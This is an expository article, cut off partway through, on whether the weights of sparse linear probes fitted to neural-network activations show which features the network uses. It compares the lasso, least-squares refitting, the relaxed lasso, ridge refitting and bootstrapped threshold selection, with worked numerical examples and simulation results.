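# Thresholding and refitting sparse linear probes: do the weights show which features a neural network uses?

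## What a sparse probe measures and what an unbiased attribution would be

A sparse linear probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of an input, such as a text or an image, from a few of the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, fit these probes for two reasons. A probe that predicts well is evidence that the network's internal state contains information about the property. And because most of the probe's weights are zero, the internal units with nonzero weights form a short list, which people often take to be the units the network itself relies on.

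Whether a sparse probe's weights show which features a network uses depends both on how well the fitting procedure estimates them and on what they would mean if it estimated them perfectly. The lasso, a common procedure, shrinks weights toward zero. To correct this, statisticians use the lasso to select variables, then refit those variables without the shrinkage. Refitting is meant to remove bias from the weights, but bias is undefined until we specify what the weights should equal.

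### A sentiment probe

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote short film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is" and ran them through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A word like "great" should score high after a positive review, and a word like "terrible" after a negative one. The model computes these scores through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. Tigges and colleagues recorded the activation vector at the adjective, labelled it positive or negative according to the words in the prompt, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart.

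That classifier is a linear probe. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$\hat y = w^\top a + b,$$

and the fitting adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, while the network stays as it was. Logistic regression passes this linear score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define the plainer version for a numerical target, where the probe minimises squared error. The theory of refitting is simplest in that version, so the definitions below assume it, with the label coded as $+1$ for a positive review and $-1$ for a negative one.

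Researchers still routinely use probes of this kind. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) train one on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, using eight scores that measure how far a text's activations point toward joy, anger, fear and other emotions. They note that the probe measures how much sentiment information can be recovered from the activations, but does not show whether the unmodified model uses it.

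### Units that a sparse probe can select

The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found was not sparse, and they had not expected it to be. They were probing the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer (the design behind most language models) adds its output. The individual coordinates of that sum are not special, because one could essentially rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a network that computes the same thing with different coordinates. Whether a probe needs only a few coordinates would therefore depend on the choice of axes.

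Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, separately. This breaks the rotational symmetry and makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) fits sparse probes to neurons for this reason. It also describes the main obstacle, superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several neurons, and many neurons then respond to several unrelated things.

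Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

The directions $d_i$ stay the same for every input, while the strengths $f_i$, called latents, vary, and most are zero on any one input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary with 16,384 entries for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

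Interpretability papers use "feature" in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French. Below, a feature is a unit of the network's internal representation that a probe can weight, either a neuron or an SAE latent, and the label is the property the probe predicts.

A sparse probe, then, is a linear probe with most of its weights exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights make up its support,

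$$S = \{\, j : w_j \neq 0 \,\}.$$

Finding a good support by brute force is hard because 16,384 latents allow more than $10^{35}$ supports of size ten. Practitioners therefore rank features by some score or use a penalty to select them. Gurnee and colleagues then train a new probe on the selected neurons. This is already a select-and-refit procedure, though their purpose was to locate neurons rather than to correct weights.

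*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) did much to make the short list attractive. The researchers trained a language model on Amazon product reviews and fitted sentiment classifiers to its 4,096 internal units, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. One unit stood out, and a simple cut-off on its value classified 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The researchers then fixed that unit's value while the model wrote, and it produced mostly favourable reviews at $+1$ and mostly unfavourable ones at $-1$. This second experiment was needed to show that the unit affected the model's writing as well as predicting sentiment, because the classifier's weights did not guarantee it.

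### Least squares, bias and variance

Suppose a researcher has $n$ reviews and $p$ features. The matrix $X$ has one row per review and one column per feature, and $y$ holds the labels. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. With the variables centred at zero, so that no constant is needed, the solution is

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

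For a single feature, this is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. With several features, the inverse matrix accounts for the overlap between them.

The formula works only if no column of $X$ is a weighted sum of the others, and that condition always fails when there are more features than reviews. Emneby and colleagues use 8,000 prompts for a vector of 4,096 activations, which is enough for a unique answer. With 16,384 latents and a few thousand labelled reviews, there are infinitely many least-squares solutions, so some features must be removed before OLS has a single answer.

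Now imagine drawing a new sample of $n$ reviews again and again and refitting the probe each time. The estimated weight of feature $j$ will scatter. Its bias is the distance from the centre of the scatter to the value it is meant to estimate, $\theta_j$, and its variance is the spread around that centre:

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat\beta_j) = E[\hat\beta_j] - \theta_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = E\big[(\hat\beta_j - E[\hat\beta_j])^2\big].$$

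The average squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. An estimator with some bias and little variance can therefore be closer to its target, on average, than an unbiased estimator with high variance. Ding (2024) points out in *Linear Model and Extensions* that this can happen in modern applications with many covariates. Shrinking weights toward zero may work well for prediction, but it makes the weights harder to interpret.

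We can estimate a weight's variance by resampling the data, without choosing a target $\theta_j$, but we need a target to define the weight's bias. In textbooks, the target is the true coefficient in an assumed model. The Gauss–Markov model assumes that $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, with errors that average zero, have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and are uncorrelated, and Ding proves that OLS then has expectation $\beta$ and covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. But a reviewer's opinion of a film isn't plausibly a weighted sum of GPT-2's activations plus noise, so a probe's target has to come from somewhere else. There are at least three reasonable candidates.

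### Predictive weights

One candidate is the best linear predictor one could build with unlimited data. Let $P$ be the population of reviews, with their activations and labels. The predictive weights are

$$\beta(P) = \arg\min_{\beta} E\big[(y - \beta^\top a)^2\big] = E[a a^\top]^{-1} E[a\,y] .$$

Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, recommend treating $\beta(P)$ as what a regression estimates when its linear model is only an approximation. Defining $\beta(P)$ requires finite variances and features that are not exact linear combinations of one another, but it does not require a linear relation between activations and label. If the reviews are drawn independently, OLS is asymptotically unbiased for $\beta(P)$, meaning any bias becomes negligible as the sample grows.

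*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes $\beta(P)$ from a conditional target, $\beta(X) = E[\hat\beta \mid X]$, the average estimate when the activations stay fixed and only the labels are redrawn. OLS is exactly unbiased for this target by definition. But if the true relation is curved, the target changes from one finite sample of reviews to the next.

Curvature also makes $\beta(P)$ depend on which texts are in the population. A probe fitted to film reviews and one fitted to tweets may therefore estimate different values, and both estimates may be accurate.

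The predictive weight of a feature also depends on which other features are in the predictor. Take two latents, each with mean zero and variance one, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Suppose the best predictor from both gives each a weight of 1. The best predictor from either latent alone gives it a weight of $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, because it also captures part of the omitted latent's contribution. OLS on that one latent is unbiased for 1.5 but off by 0.5 as an estimate of 1. Both weights are correct for their own set of features, so we must specify which set defines the target of a select-and-refit method. The target can be the best weights $\beta_S(P)$ on the selected features, which Berk and colleagues adopt after selection, or the weights those same features would have in the best predictor from all features. The two agree when the omitted features have zero weight in the full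 predictor, but otherwise they usually differ.

### The readout

The second candidate comes from the network and not from the labels. Everything that happens after a given layer is a function of that layer's activations. For the film prompts a natural summary of the output is the margin

$$M(x) = \mathrm{logit}(\text{great}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{terrible}).$$

Khan and colleagues use the difference in log-probability between the answers "positive" and "negative", which is the same kind of quantity, since the term that turns logits into probabilities cancels. The readout is the way this margin depends on the activations. To first order it is the gradient: for feature $i$,

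$$r_i(x) = \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial f_i},$$

the change in the margin per unit of change in the feature, for a small change. For an SAE latent that is the slope of $M$ along the direction $d_i$.

No estimation is needed at the end of a transformer, because the last operation, the unembedding, multiplies the final activation vector by one fixed weight vector per token. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, treat the unembedding as one of the linear interfaces through which the network passes information on. The readout there is the vector for "great" minus the vector for "terrible", which is the same for every review and can be looked up in the model's parameters. At earlier layers, the relation to the output is nonlinear because of the layers that follow, so the gradient changes from review to review and has to be averaged. Tiwari and colleagues average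 the absolute gradient over a dataset, which shows how sensitive the output is to a latent but loses the direction of the effect. Averaging the signed gradient keeps the direction, but opposite effects can cancel.

The sentiment label appears nowhere in this definition. One could compute the readout for a million unlabelled reviews.

### The ablation effect

The last candidate is what happens when the feature is gone. Ablation means removing a feature's contribution while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. For an SAE latent, Tiwari and colleagues subtract its term from the activation vector and let the computation carry on. The average effect on the margin is

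$$\Delta_i = E\big[M(h) - M(h - f_i d_i)\big].$$

Tigges and colleagues distinguish three kinds of removal: setting a component to zero, setting it to its average over a dataset, and directional ablation, which changes the activations only along one chosen direction. The choice can matter a good deal. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.1 on positive reviews and 1.9 on negative ones, with a readout of 1 on both, setting it to zero on a positive review lowers the margin by 2.1, while setting it to its average of 2 lowers the margin by 0.1. Only the smaller figure reflects how much the neuron helps tell positive reviews from negative ones.

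When a latent's contribution is small, the effect of ablating it on a single review is roughly $f_i\, r_i$, its strength times its readout slope. A latent that never fires on film reviews has an ablation effect of zero on them, however steep its slope. For large contributions, the approximation can be too high or too low, because the gradient only describes how the output changes near the original activation. The effects of removing two features separately also need not add up to the effect of removing both.

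These quantities have different units. A predictive weight is measured in label per unit of activation, a readout in logits per unit of activation, and an ablation effect in logits. Any comparison has to put them on a common scale or compare only their rankings. Tiwari and colleagues compare rankings with a probe for true and false statements, ranking the same latents by probe alignment and by gradient before ablating sets of them. Their alignment score is $w^\top d_i$, the overlap between a latent's direction $d_i$ and the weights $w$ of a probe fitted to the whole activation vector. This score is closely related to a predictive weight, but it generally differs from the weight the latent would get in a regression on the latents themselves.

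### The question in two parts

A select-and-refit method chooses a support and then runs OLS on it. Let $\hat\beta_i$ be the weight it gives feature $i$, $\beta_i$ the predictive weight, and $r_i$ the network's average readout, rescaled to match. Then

$$E[\hat\beta_i] - r_i = \big(E[\hat\beta_i] - \beta_i\big) + \big(\beta_i - r_i\big),$$

and the same identity holds with a rescaled ablation effect in place of $r_i$.

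The first bracket is the bias from selecting and refitting when estimating the predictive weights. These estimates can be biased because the same data are usually used both to choose the features and to set their weights. The second bracket is the difference between two fixed quantities, one determined by the labels and the population of texts, the other by the network's computation on those texts, so a better fitting procedure does not change it. Refitted weights are an unbiased attribution to the network only if the two brackets sum to zero, which requires both to be zero unless they happen to cancel.

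## How the lasso shrinks weights and how refitting restores them

The lasso chooses a probe's weights by minimising squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total absolute size of the weights:

$$\tfrac12\,\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|_1, \qquad \|\beta\|_1 = \sum_j |\beta_j| .$$

The researcher sets $\lambda$, the penalty per unit of absolute weight. The factor of one half only simplifies the algebra. Some papers omit it, and others also divide by the number of observations, but these choices only change the scale of $\lambda$.

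Ridge regression, an older method, penalises squared weights instead of their absolute values. Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) explain the difference in *Least angle and $\ell_1$ penalized regression*. A squared penalty pushes a weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the push fades as the weight gets small and the weight never quite reaches zero. The absolute penalty pushes every nonzero weight equally hard, which produces exact zeros but also shrinks the large weights that the model should keep.

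### The size of the shrinkage

At the lasso solution $\hat\beta$, no small change to a weight can lower the objective. For a feature with a nonzero weight, this means that the slope of the squared error exactly balances the slope of the penalty:

$$X_j^\top (y - X\hat\beta) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j).$$

The left side measures how much feature $j$ overlaps with the part of the label that the probe does not explain. Least squares would reduce this overlap to zero, but the lasso stops reducing it at $\lambda$. A feature whose remaining overlap is below $\lambda$ gets zero weight.

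Now collect the selected features. Let $X_S$ hold their columns and let $s$ be the vector of their signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The conditions become $X_S^\top(y - X_S\hat\beta_S) = \lambda s$, and solving for the weights gives

$$\hat\beta_S^{\text{lasso}} = \underbrace{(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}X_S^\top y}_{\text{least squares on } S} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\,(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s}_{\text{shrinkage}} .$$

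The formula holds when no selected column is a weighted sum of the others. Refitting deletes the second term.

In the simplest case, the features are orthonormal, meaning that the columns of $X$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix. The lasso then moves each selected weight toward zero by exactly $\lambda$. Suppose least squares gives three features the weights 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the lasso weights are 1.5, 0.3 and 0. Refitting on the two selected features gives 2.0, 0.8 and 0.

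Because the lasso subtracts a fixed amount, it changes the ratios between weights as well as their sizes. The top feature's weight is 2.5 times the next one's under least squares and 5 times under the lasso. Multiplying all the lasso weights by a constant would not restore the original ratio. Anyone who reads the weights as shares of credit would give the smaller feature half as much credit, relative to the top feature, as it has under least squares. The refit restores the ratio of 2.5 but still leaves out the feature that the lasso dropped.

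### Shrinkage among correlated features

Neurons and latents usually overlap, and the matrix $(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}$ then strongly affects the shrinkage. Suppose two features have columns of length one and a correlation of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is still 0.5. If the lasso gives both positive weights, each shrinks by $0.5/(1+0.9)$, or about 0.26. If one weight is positive and the other negative, each shrinks by $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. The two features are nearly duplicates, so the difference between them is small, and a probe can use it only with large weights of opposite sign, which add a lot to the penalty.

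With three features, the lasso can even reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose feature A has a correlation of 0.6 with both B and C, which are uncorrelated with each other, and least squares gives A a weight of $-0.16$ and B and C weights of 1.71 each. The lasso with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives A a weight of $+0.20$ and B and C weights of 1.00 each. Shrinking the weights on B and C leaves part of the label unexplained, and a positive weight on A explains some of that part because A is correlated with both.

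Refitting in this example turns A's weight from positive to negative. In a sentiment probe, A would go from counting toward a positive review to counting against one. Chzhen, Hebiri and Salmon (2017), in *On Lasso refitting strategies*, regard such flips as a problem for interpretation and study refits that keep the lasso's signs. Least squares under that constraint would give A a weight of zero and B and C weights of 1.62 each. But A's positive sign was a by-product of shrinkage, so if the least-squares weights are close to the target, the constraint prevents the refit from correcting an error. In that case, a sign flip is better treated as a warning about correlated features than as a fault of the refit.

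### The relaxed lasso

In the plain lasso, $\lambda$ controls both which features enter the model and how much their weights shrink. Hesterberg and colleagues explain that a large $\lambda$ keeps irrelevant features out but shrinks the weights of relevant ones so much that predictions get worse. Tuning $\lambda$ for prediction therefore leads to a smaller value, which lets in irrelevant features with small weights. Meinshausen (2007) found that the lasso selects many such features when $\lambda$ is chosen by cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out data.

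Meinshausen's remedy, the relaxed lasso, uses one penalty for selection and a smaller one for estimation. The ordinary lasso with penalty $\lambda$ first selects a support $S_\lambda$. A second fit then uses only those features:

$$\hat\beta^{\lambda,\phi} = \arg\min_{\mathrm{supp}(\beta)\,\subseteq\, S_\lambda} \; \tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \phi\lambda\|\beta\|_1, \qquad 0 \le \phi \le 1 .$$

Setting $\phi = 1$ gives the lasso, and $\phi = 0$ gives the plain least-squares refit, which Efron and colleagues had already proposed in 2004. In the orthonormal example, $\phi = 0.5$ gives weights of 1.75, 0.55 and 0. For orthogonal features, the family ranges from soft thresholding, which moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount, to hard thresholding, which either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it.

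Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simpler version that blends the two sets of weights directly:

$$\hat\beta^{\text{relax}} = \gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{LS}} .$$

On the selected features, the blend equals the least-squares weights minus $\gamma\lambda(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s$, so $\gamma$ is the fraction of the shrinkage that remains. *Generalized Ridge Refitting for the Lasso and Prediction Improvement Bounds* (Liu, 2026) shows that the blend agrees with Meinshausen's version as long as the second fit keeps the lasso's support and signs. The example with A, B and C breaks that condition. As $\phi$ falls from 1 to 0, A's weight in Meinshausen's version reaches zero at $\phi = 0.44$ and stays there until $\phi = 0.04$, whereas in the blend it passes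 through zero without stopping.

Hastie and colleagues compared the relaxed lasso with the plain lasso and with two methods that select variables without shrinking their coefficients. Best subset selection looks for the $k$ variables that give the best least-squares fit, and forward stepwise selection adds variables one at a time. They generated artificial data sets ranging from 100 observations of 10 variables to 50 observations of 1,000 variables. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise) from 0.05 to 6.

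When the signal-to-noise ratio was low, the lasso predicted better than the unshrunk methods, because shrinkage reduced the variance of its weights enough to outweigh the bias it added. At high ratios the bias outweighed the reduction in variance, and the unshrunk methods predicted better. In one set of runs with moderately correlated variables, they overtook the lasso at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations of 10 variables, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations of 100 variables. With 1,000 variables, they often never overtook it. The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every configuration, because it behaved like the lasso in noisy data and removed most of the shrinkage in clean data. In clean data it also selected fewer variables than the plain lasso, which could avoid over-shrinking the real variables only by lowering $\lambda$ and admitting more false ones.

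Probes may often work with cleaner data than statisticians are used to. Hastie and colleagues consider signal-to-noise ratios above 2 rare in practice. Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit classifies film reviews with 92.3% accuracy. If half the reviews are positive and half negative, and the errors fall equally on both groups, the unit explains about 72% of the label's variance, a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 2.5. When a network represents a label this clearly, shrinkage helps little unless there are very few labelled examples compared with features.

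These simulations measured prediction, however, and tuned $\gamma$ for prediction. The main error measure was

$$\frac{(\hat\beta-\beta_0)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\beta-\beta_0)}{\beta_0^\top\Sigma\,\beta_0},$$

where $\beta_0$ holds the true weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the variables. When two variables are nearly duplicates, one weight can be far too high and the other far too low with almost no effect on this measure. The tuning may also settle on a $\gamma$ near 1, in which case a probe fitted with the relaxed lasso still has shrunken weights. Anyone who reports such weights should report $\gamma$ with them.

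Other methods reduce the shrinkage of large weights without a separate refit. The adaptive lasso penalises a feature less when an initial estimate of its weight is larger. SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) replaces the absolute-value penalty with one that levels off for large weights, which makes the optimisation problem harder. In *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, Chang and Chen (2025) chose the relaxed lasso as their main bias-corrected benchmark because earlier comparisons had found that it performed at least as well as a close relative of SCAD. They add that many standard methods fail when there are clusters of highly correlated predictors.

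### What least squares after the lasso guarantees

If the lasso selects exactly the right features, the refit is the regression a researcher would have run knowing those features from the start. In practice, the lasso may miss relevant features and include irrelevant ones. *Some sharp performance bounds for least squares regression with $L_1$ regularization* (2009) noted that when the lasso has dropped relevant features, it is hard to rule out that refitting does harm. It proposed running the lasso a second time without penalizing the features selected in the first round, so that a dropped feature could still return.

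*Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2013) settled much of the question for prediction. Its results suit probes because they do not assume that the outcome is exactly a weighted sum of a few features. The benchmark is the best approximation that uses $s$ features, where $s$ balances the approximation error against the added error from estimating more weights. A researcher who knew those features could predict with a typical error of order $\sigma\sqrt{s/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, provided the approximation error is no larger. The lasso, which has to select features from $p$ candidates, has a typical error of order $\sigma\sqrt{s\log p/n}$. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the extra factor $\sqrt{\log p}$ is about 3.

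Belloni and Chernozhukov prove that least squares after the lasso converges at least as fast as the lasso, with a smaller bias, even when the lasso misses some of the $s$ features. They explain that the lasso omits only features with fairly small weights, so the refit loses little by leaving them out. The refit converges strictly faster than the lasso when the selected set contains all $s$ features and few others. The proof also needs a limit on the number of wrongly selected features, which they provide by showing that the lasso selects at most a constant multiple of $s$ features. These results assume that small groups of features are not too close to collinear.

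The guarantee covers the probe's predictions, not its individual weights. In the earlier two-latent example, if the lasso drops one latent, the refitted weight on the other estimates 1.5 instead of 1. The predictions are affected less than the weight, because the remaining latent carries some of the dropped latent's information.

The lasso can also produce false inclusions, and an obvious response is to delete small weights before refitting. Belloni and Chernozhukov compare two ways of choosing the cut-off. The traditional cut-off is a fixed multiple of the penalty. At its smallest, it is twice the amount by which the lasso shrinks an orthogonal feature's weight. In the orthonormal example, the cut-off is therefore 1.0, which removes the feature with a lasso weight of 0.3 even though its least-squares weight is 0.8. The traditional rule works well only if the relevant weights are clearly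 separated from zero.

Their alternative, the fitness-based threshold, is the highest cut-off at which the refitted probe still fits the sample better than the lasso by a set margin. They recommend a margin of half the improvement from refitting on all the selected features. In the orthonormal example, the full refit lowers the sum of squared errors by 0.50 compared with the lasso, so the thresholded refit must lower it by at least 0.25. Deleting the feature with weight 0.8 would raise the error above the lasso's, so the rule keeps that feature.

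They tested these rules on simulated data with 100 observations of 500 variables, where every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.5 and five variables were relevant. With very weak signals, all the methods performed about equally. With intermediate signals, the plain refit and the fitness-based version clearly beat both the lasso and the traditional threshold, which deleted relevant variables. With strong signals, both thresholded versions did better than the plain refit because they removed irrelevant variables.

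### When refitting makes the weights worse

Lederer (2013), in *Trust, but Verify*, drops the assumption that the features are only weakly correlated. His theorem gives the exact distance between the refitted weights $\bar\beta$ and the lasso weights $\hat\beta$. In the convention used above it is

$$\|\bar\beta - \hat\beta\|_q = \lambda\,\big\|(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s\big\|_q$$

for every $q > 0$, where $q = 1$ adds up the absolute differences and $q = 2$ gives the ordinary Euclidean distance. (His own formula has $\lambda/2$, because he does not halve the squared error.) This is the length of the shrinkage term, so it is small when the selected features are nearly orthogonal and can become enormous when they are nearly collinear. The same quantity, with $q = 1$, appears in his upper bound on how much refitting can worsen predictions.

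The distance alone is not enough to tell which set of weights is closer to the true weights. Lederer tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidate variables and known true weights that rose in equal steps to 1, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The results below give the mean squared prediction error and the mean Euclidean distance from the true weights. The baseline is the distance for a probe whose weights are all zero.

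| Observations | Relevant variables | Correlation between columns | Prediction error: lasso | Prediction error: refit | Weight error: lasso | Weight error: refit | Weight error: all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | about 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0003 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2 | about 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 20 | about 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 2.19 | 3.51 | 2.68 |

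With plenty of data and uncorrelated columns, refitting cut the weight error by more than two thirds. With two relevant variables among strongly correlated columns, it halved the prediction error but barely improved the weights. With 20 relevant variables, the refit did worse than the lasso on both measures, and its weights were further from the true weights than if they had all been set to zero.

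The counts of selected variables help explain the last result. On average, the lasso missed 8 of the 20 relevant variables and included 51 irrelevant ones, so the refit estimated about 63 weights from 100 observations of nearly identical columns. Shrinkage had limited the variance of those weights, and refitting removed that limit. The simulation does not show that refitted weights are more biased than lasso weights, since its error measure combines bias and variance. But a researcher usually has one data set, and an estimate with that much error is of little use even if it would be right on average.

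The problem was barely visible in the refit's prediction error, which was 0.057 in that setting, compared with 109 for a probe with all weights at zero. A sparse probe can thus predict extremely well even when its weights are misleading about which features matter.

Refitting can make the weights less accurate even when the lasso finds every relevant variable. In another of Lederer's settings, with 1,000 observations and correlations of about 0.5, the lasso selected all 20 relevant variables along with 50 irrelevant ones. Refitting improved predictions by about 11% but slightly raised the error in the weights, from 0.040 to 0.042.

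Lederer proposes a check that doesn't require knowing the true weights. For each selected feature, he compares the sign of its lasso weight with the sign of its entry in $(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s$, which gives the direction in which refitting will move the weight. If the signs are opposite, refitting will move the weight toward zero or past it. He refits only if the fraction of features with opposite signs is at most 0.4 when the goal is prediction, or at most 0.2 when the goal is accurate weights. In the example with A, B and C, one feature of three has opposite signs, so the rule permits refitting for prediction but not for reading the weights. In the simulation with 20 relevant variables and strongly correlated columns, the rule never permitted refitting for weight accuracy, and it permitted refitting for prediction in 12% of runs. The cut-offs are rules of thumb that he tested on six settings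 with one kind of correlation, so a probe on real activations might need different ones.

### Restoring the weights only where the data support it

Lederer's rule is all or nothing, and the relaxed lasso restores the same fraction of the shrinkage to every combination of features. Liu's method can restore more where the data determine the weights well and less where they do not. It starts from the lasso weights and penalises departures from them. In the simplest version, the second fit minimises

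$$\tfrac12\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\|\beta - \hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}\|_2^2$$

over the selected features, and the solution is

$$\hat\beta_S = \hat\beta_S^{\text{lasso}} + \lambda\,(X_S^\top X_S + \eta I)^{-1}s .$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the full refit, and as $\eta$ grows the weights approach the lasso's. Earlier procedures also followed the lasso with a ridge regression, and *Beyond Support in Two-Stage Variable Selection* (2015) compares one from 2013 with least-squares refitting. Liu's general version replaces $\eta$ with any quadratic penalty, and one choice of penalty gives exactly the blend of Hastie and colleagues.

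For the pair of features with a correlation of 0.9, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and both weights positive, a full refit adds 0.26 to each weight. The ridge version with $\eta = 0.4$ adds 0.22, or 83% of the full correction. If the weights have opposite signs, the full refit moves each by 5 and the ridge version moves each by 1, or 20%. The extra term reduces the correction mainly in the difference between the two weights, because the data contain little information about how near-duplicate features differ.

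Liu also splits the improvement in prediction over the lasso into a gain and a noise term. For the full refit, the total squared prediction error changes by

$$\|X\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}} - X\beta_0\|_2^2 - \|X\bar\beta - X\beta_0\|_2^2 = \lambda^2 s^\top (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}s \;-\; 2\,\varepsilon^\top X(\bar\beta - \hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the labels. The gain is positive whenever the lasso selects anything. The noise term can have either sign, and it would average zero if the support and signs were fixed in advance. They are not, because the same labels determine which features enter. Liu bounds the average of this term when the selected set usually stays close to the relevant one, without requiring an exact match. Refitting then improves predictions on average if the gain exceeds the bound.

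For someone reading the weights, the ridge version trades some of the variance that ruined Lederer's refit for some of the lasso's bias. The remaining shrinkage on the selected features is

$$\lambda\big[(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} - (X_S^\top X_S + \eta I)^{-1}\big]s,$$

which a researcher can calculate from the fitted probe and report beside each weight.

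## Selecting by bootstrapped thresholds before refitting

All the refits above start from a lasso, whose penalty determines which features can be refitted. A researcher can also select features without a penalty, by fitting ordinary least squares to all of them, deleting the small weights and refitting the rest. Bouchard (2015) proposed such a procedure for neuroscience, called BoATS, in *Bootstrapped Adaptive Threshold Selection for Statistical Model Selection and Estimation*. Neuroscientists fit linear models that relate brain activity to stimuli or behaviour, and interpret the weights much as interpretability researchers interpret those of a probe.

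### BoATS step by step

Deleting small weights requires a threshold for what counts as small. BoATS sets this threshold using shuffled data, in which features can predict the label only by chance. For a probe, the procedure works as follows.

1. Shuffle the labels so that each one goes with a random activation vector, and fit OLS. Repeat this many times and average the size of each feature's weight, ignoring its sign. Call the result the null weight $m_j$.
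2. Return to the real labels and split the data at random into 80% for training, 10% for selection and 10% for testing.
3. Fit OLS to all the features on the training data, which gives initial weights $\hat\beta_j^{\text{init}}$.
4. For each multiple $c$ in a range, keep the features $S(c) = \{\, j : |\hat\beta_j^{\text{init}}| \ge c\, m_j \,\}$, set the other weights to zero, and refit the survivors by OLS on the same training data.
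5. Measure how well each refitted model predicts the selection data.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with 100 random splits. Choose the multiple that predicts best on average, and average the weights it gives over the splits.

The test data then show how well the final choice predicts. The only setting to tune is $c$, whereas the relaxed lasso has two.

The null weights give each feature its own cut-off. If the variables are centred, shuffling produces weights for feature $j$ with a standard deviation of

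$$s_y\sqrt{\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]_{jj}},$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the label. The usual standard error of an OLS weight has the same form, with the standard deviation of the residuals in place of $s_y$. BoATS therefore does almost the same thing as keeping every feature whose t-statistic (its weight divided by its standard error) exceeds a cut-off, and tuning that cut-off on held-out data.

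This rule can delete relevant features when they are correlated. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, their null weights are 2.3 times as large as those of an uncorrelated feature with the same variance. If the cut-off is 0.3 for an uncorrelated feature, it is therefore 0.69 for each of the pair. BoATS would then delete both if each had a weight of 0.6. Yet if the probe were fitted with only one of them, that feature would have a weight of 1.14, well above its cut-off of 0.3. A smaller multiple would keep the pair but would also keep more irrelevant features. Bouchard's simulations could not show this problem because their inputs were independent, and he left correlated designs for later work.

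### What "unbiased" means in the paper

Bouchard wants a method for sparse models to be unbiased, to set irrelevant weights exactly to zero, and to give estimates that vary little. By "unbiased" he means that the method imposes "minimal structure" on the nonzero weights. The lasso is biased in this sense because its penalty is equivalent to a Laplace prior on the weights, which has a sharp peak at zero. Ridge regression similarly corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero. OLS refitting makes no such assumption about the selected weights.

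This describes how the method works, but bias in the statistical sense defined earlier is a property of its results. A method that imposes no prior on the surviving weights can still be biased, because whether a weight survives depends on its estimated size. Bouchard does not prove that this bias is zero, but offers simulations as evidence, in which the average weights come close to the true ones.

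Those averages are taken over re-splits of the same data. Any two training sets share about 80% of their observations, so the weights vary less between re-splits than they would between new data sets. For a simple mean, the variance between re-splits is a fifth of the variance between new training sets of the same size. The spread of a BoATS weight across the 100 splits is therefore too small to serve as its standard error.

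### The simulations

The main simulation had 1,500 samples and 300 features, 100 of which had nonzero weights. Many of those weights were near the top of the range. Bouchard compared BoATS with ridge regression, the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. He tuned every method on held-out predictions.

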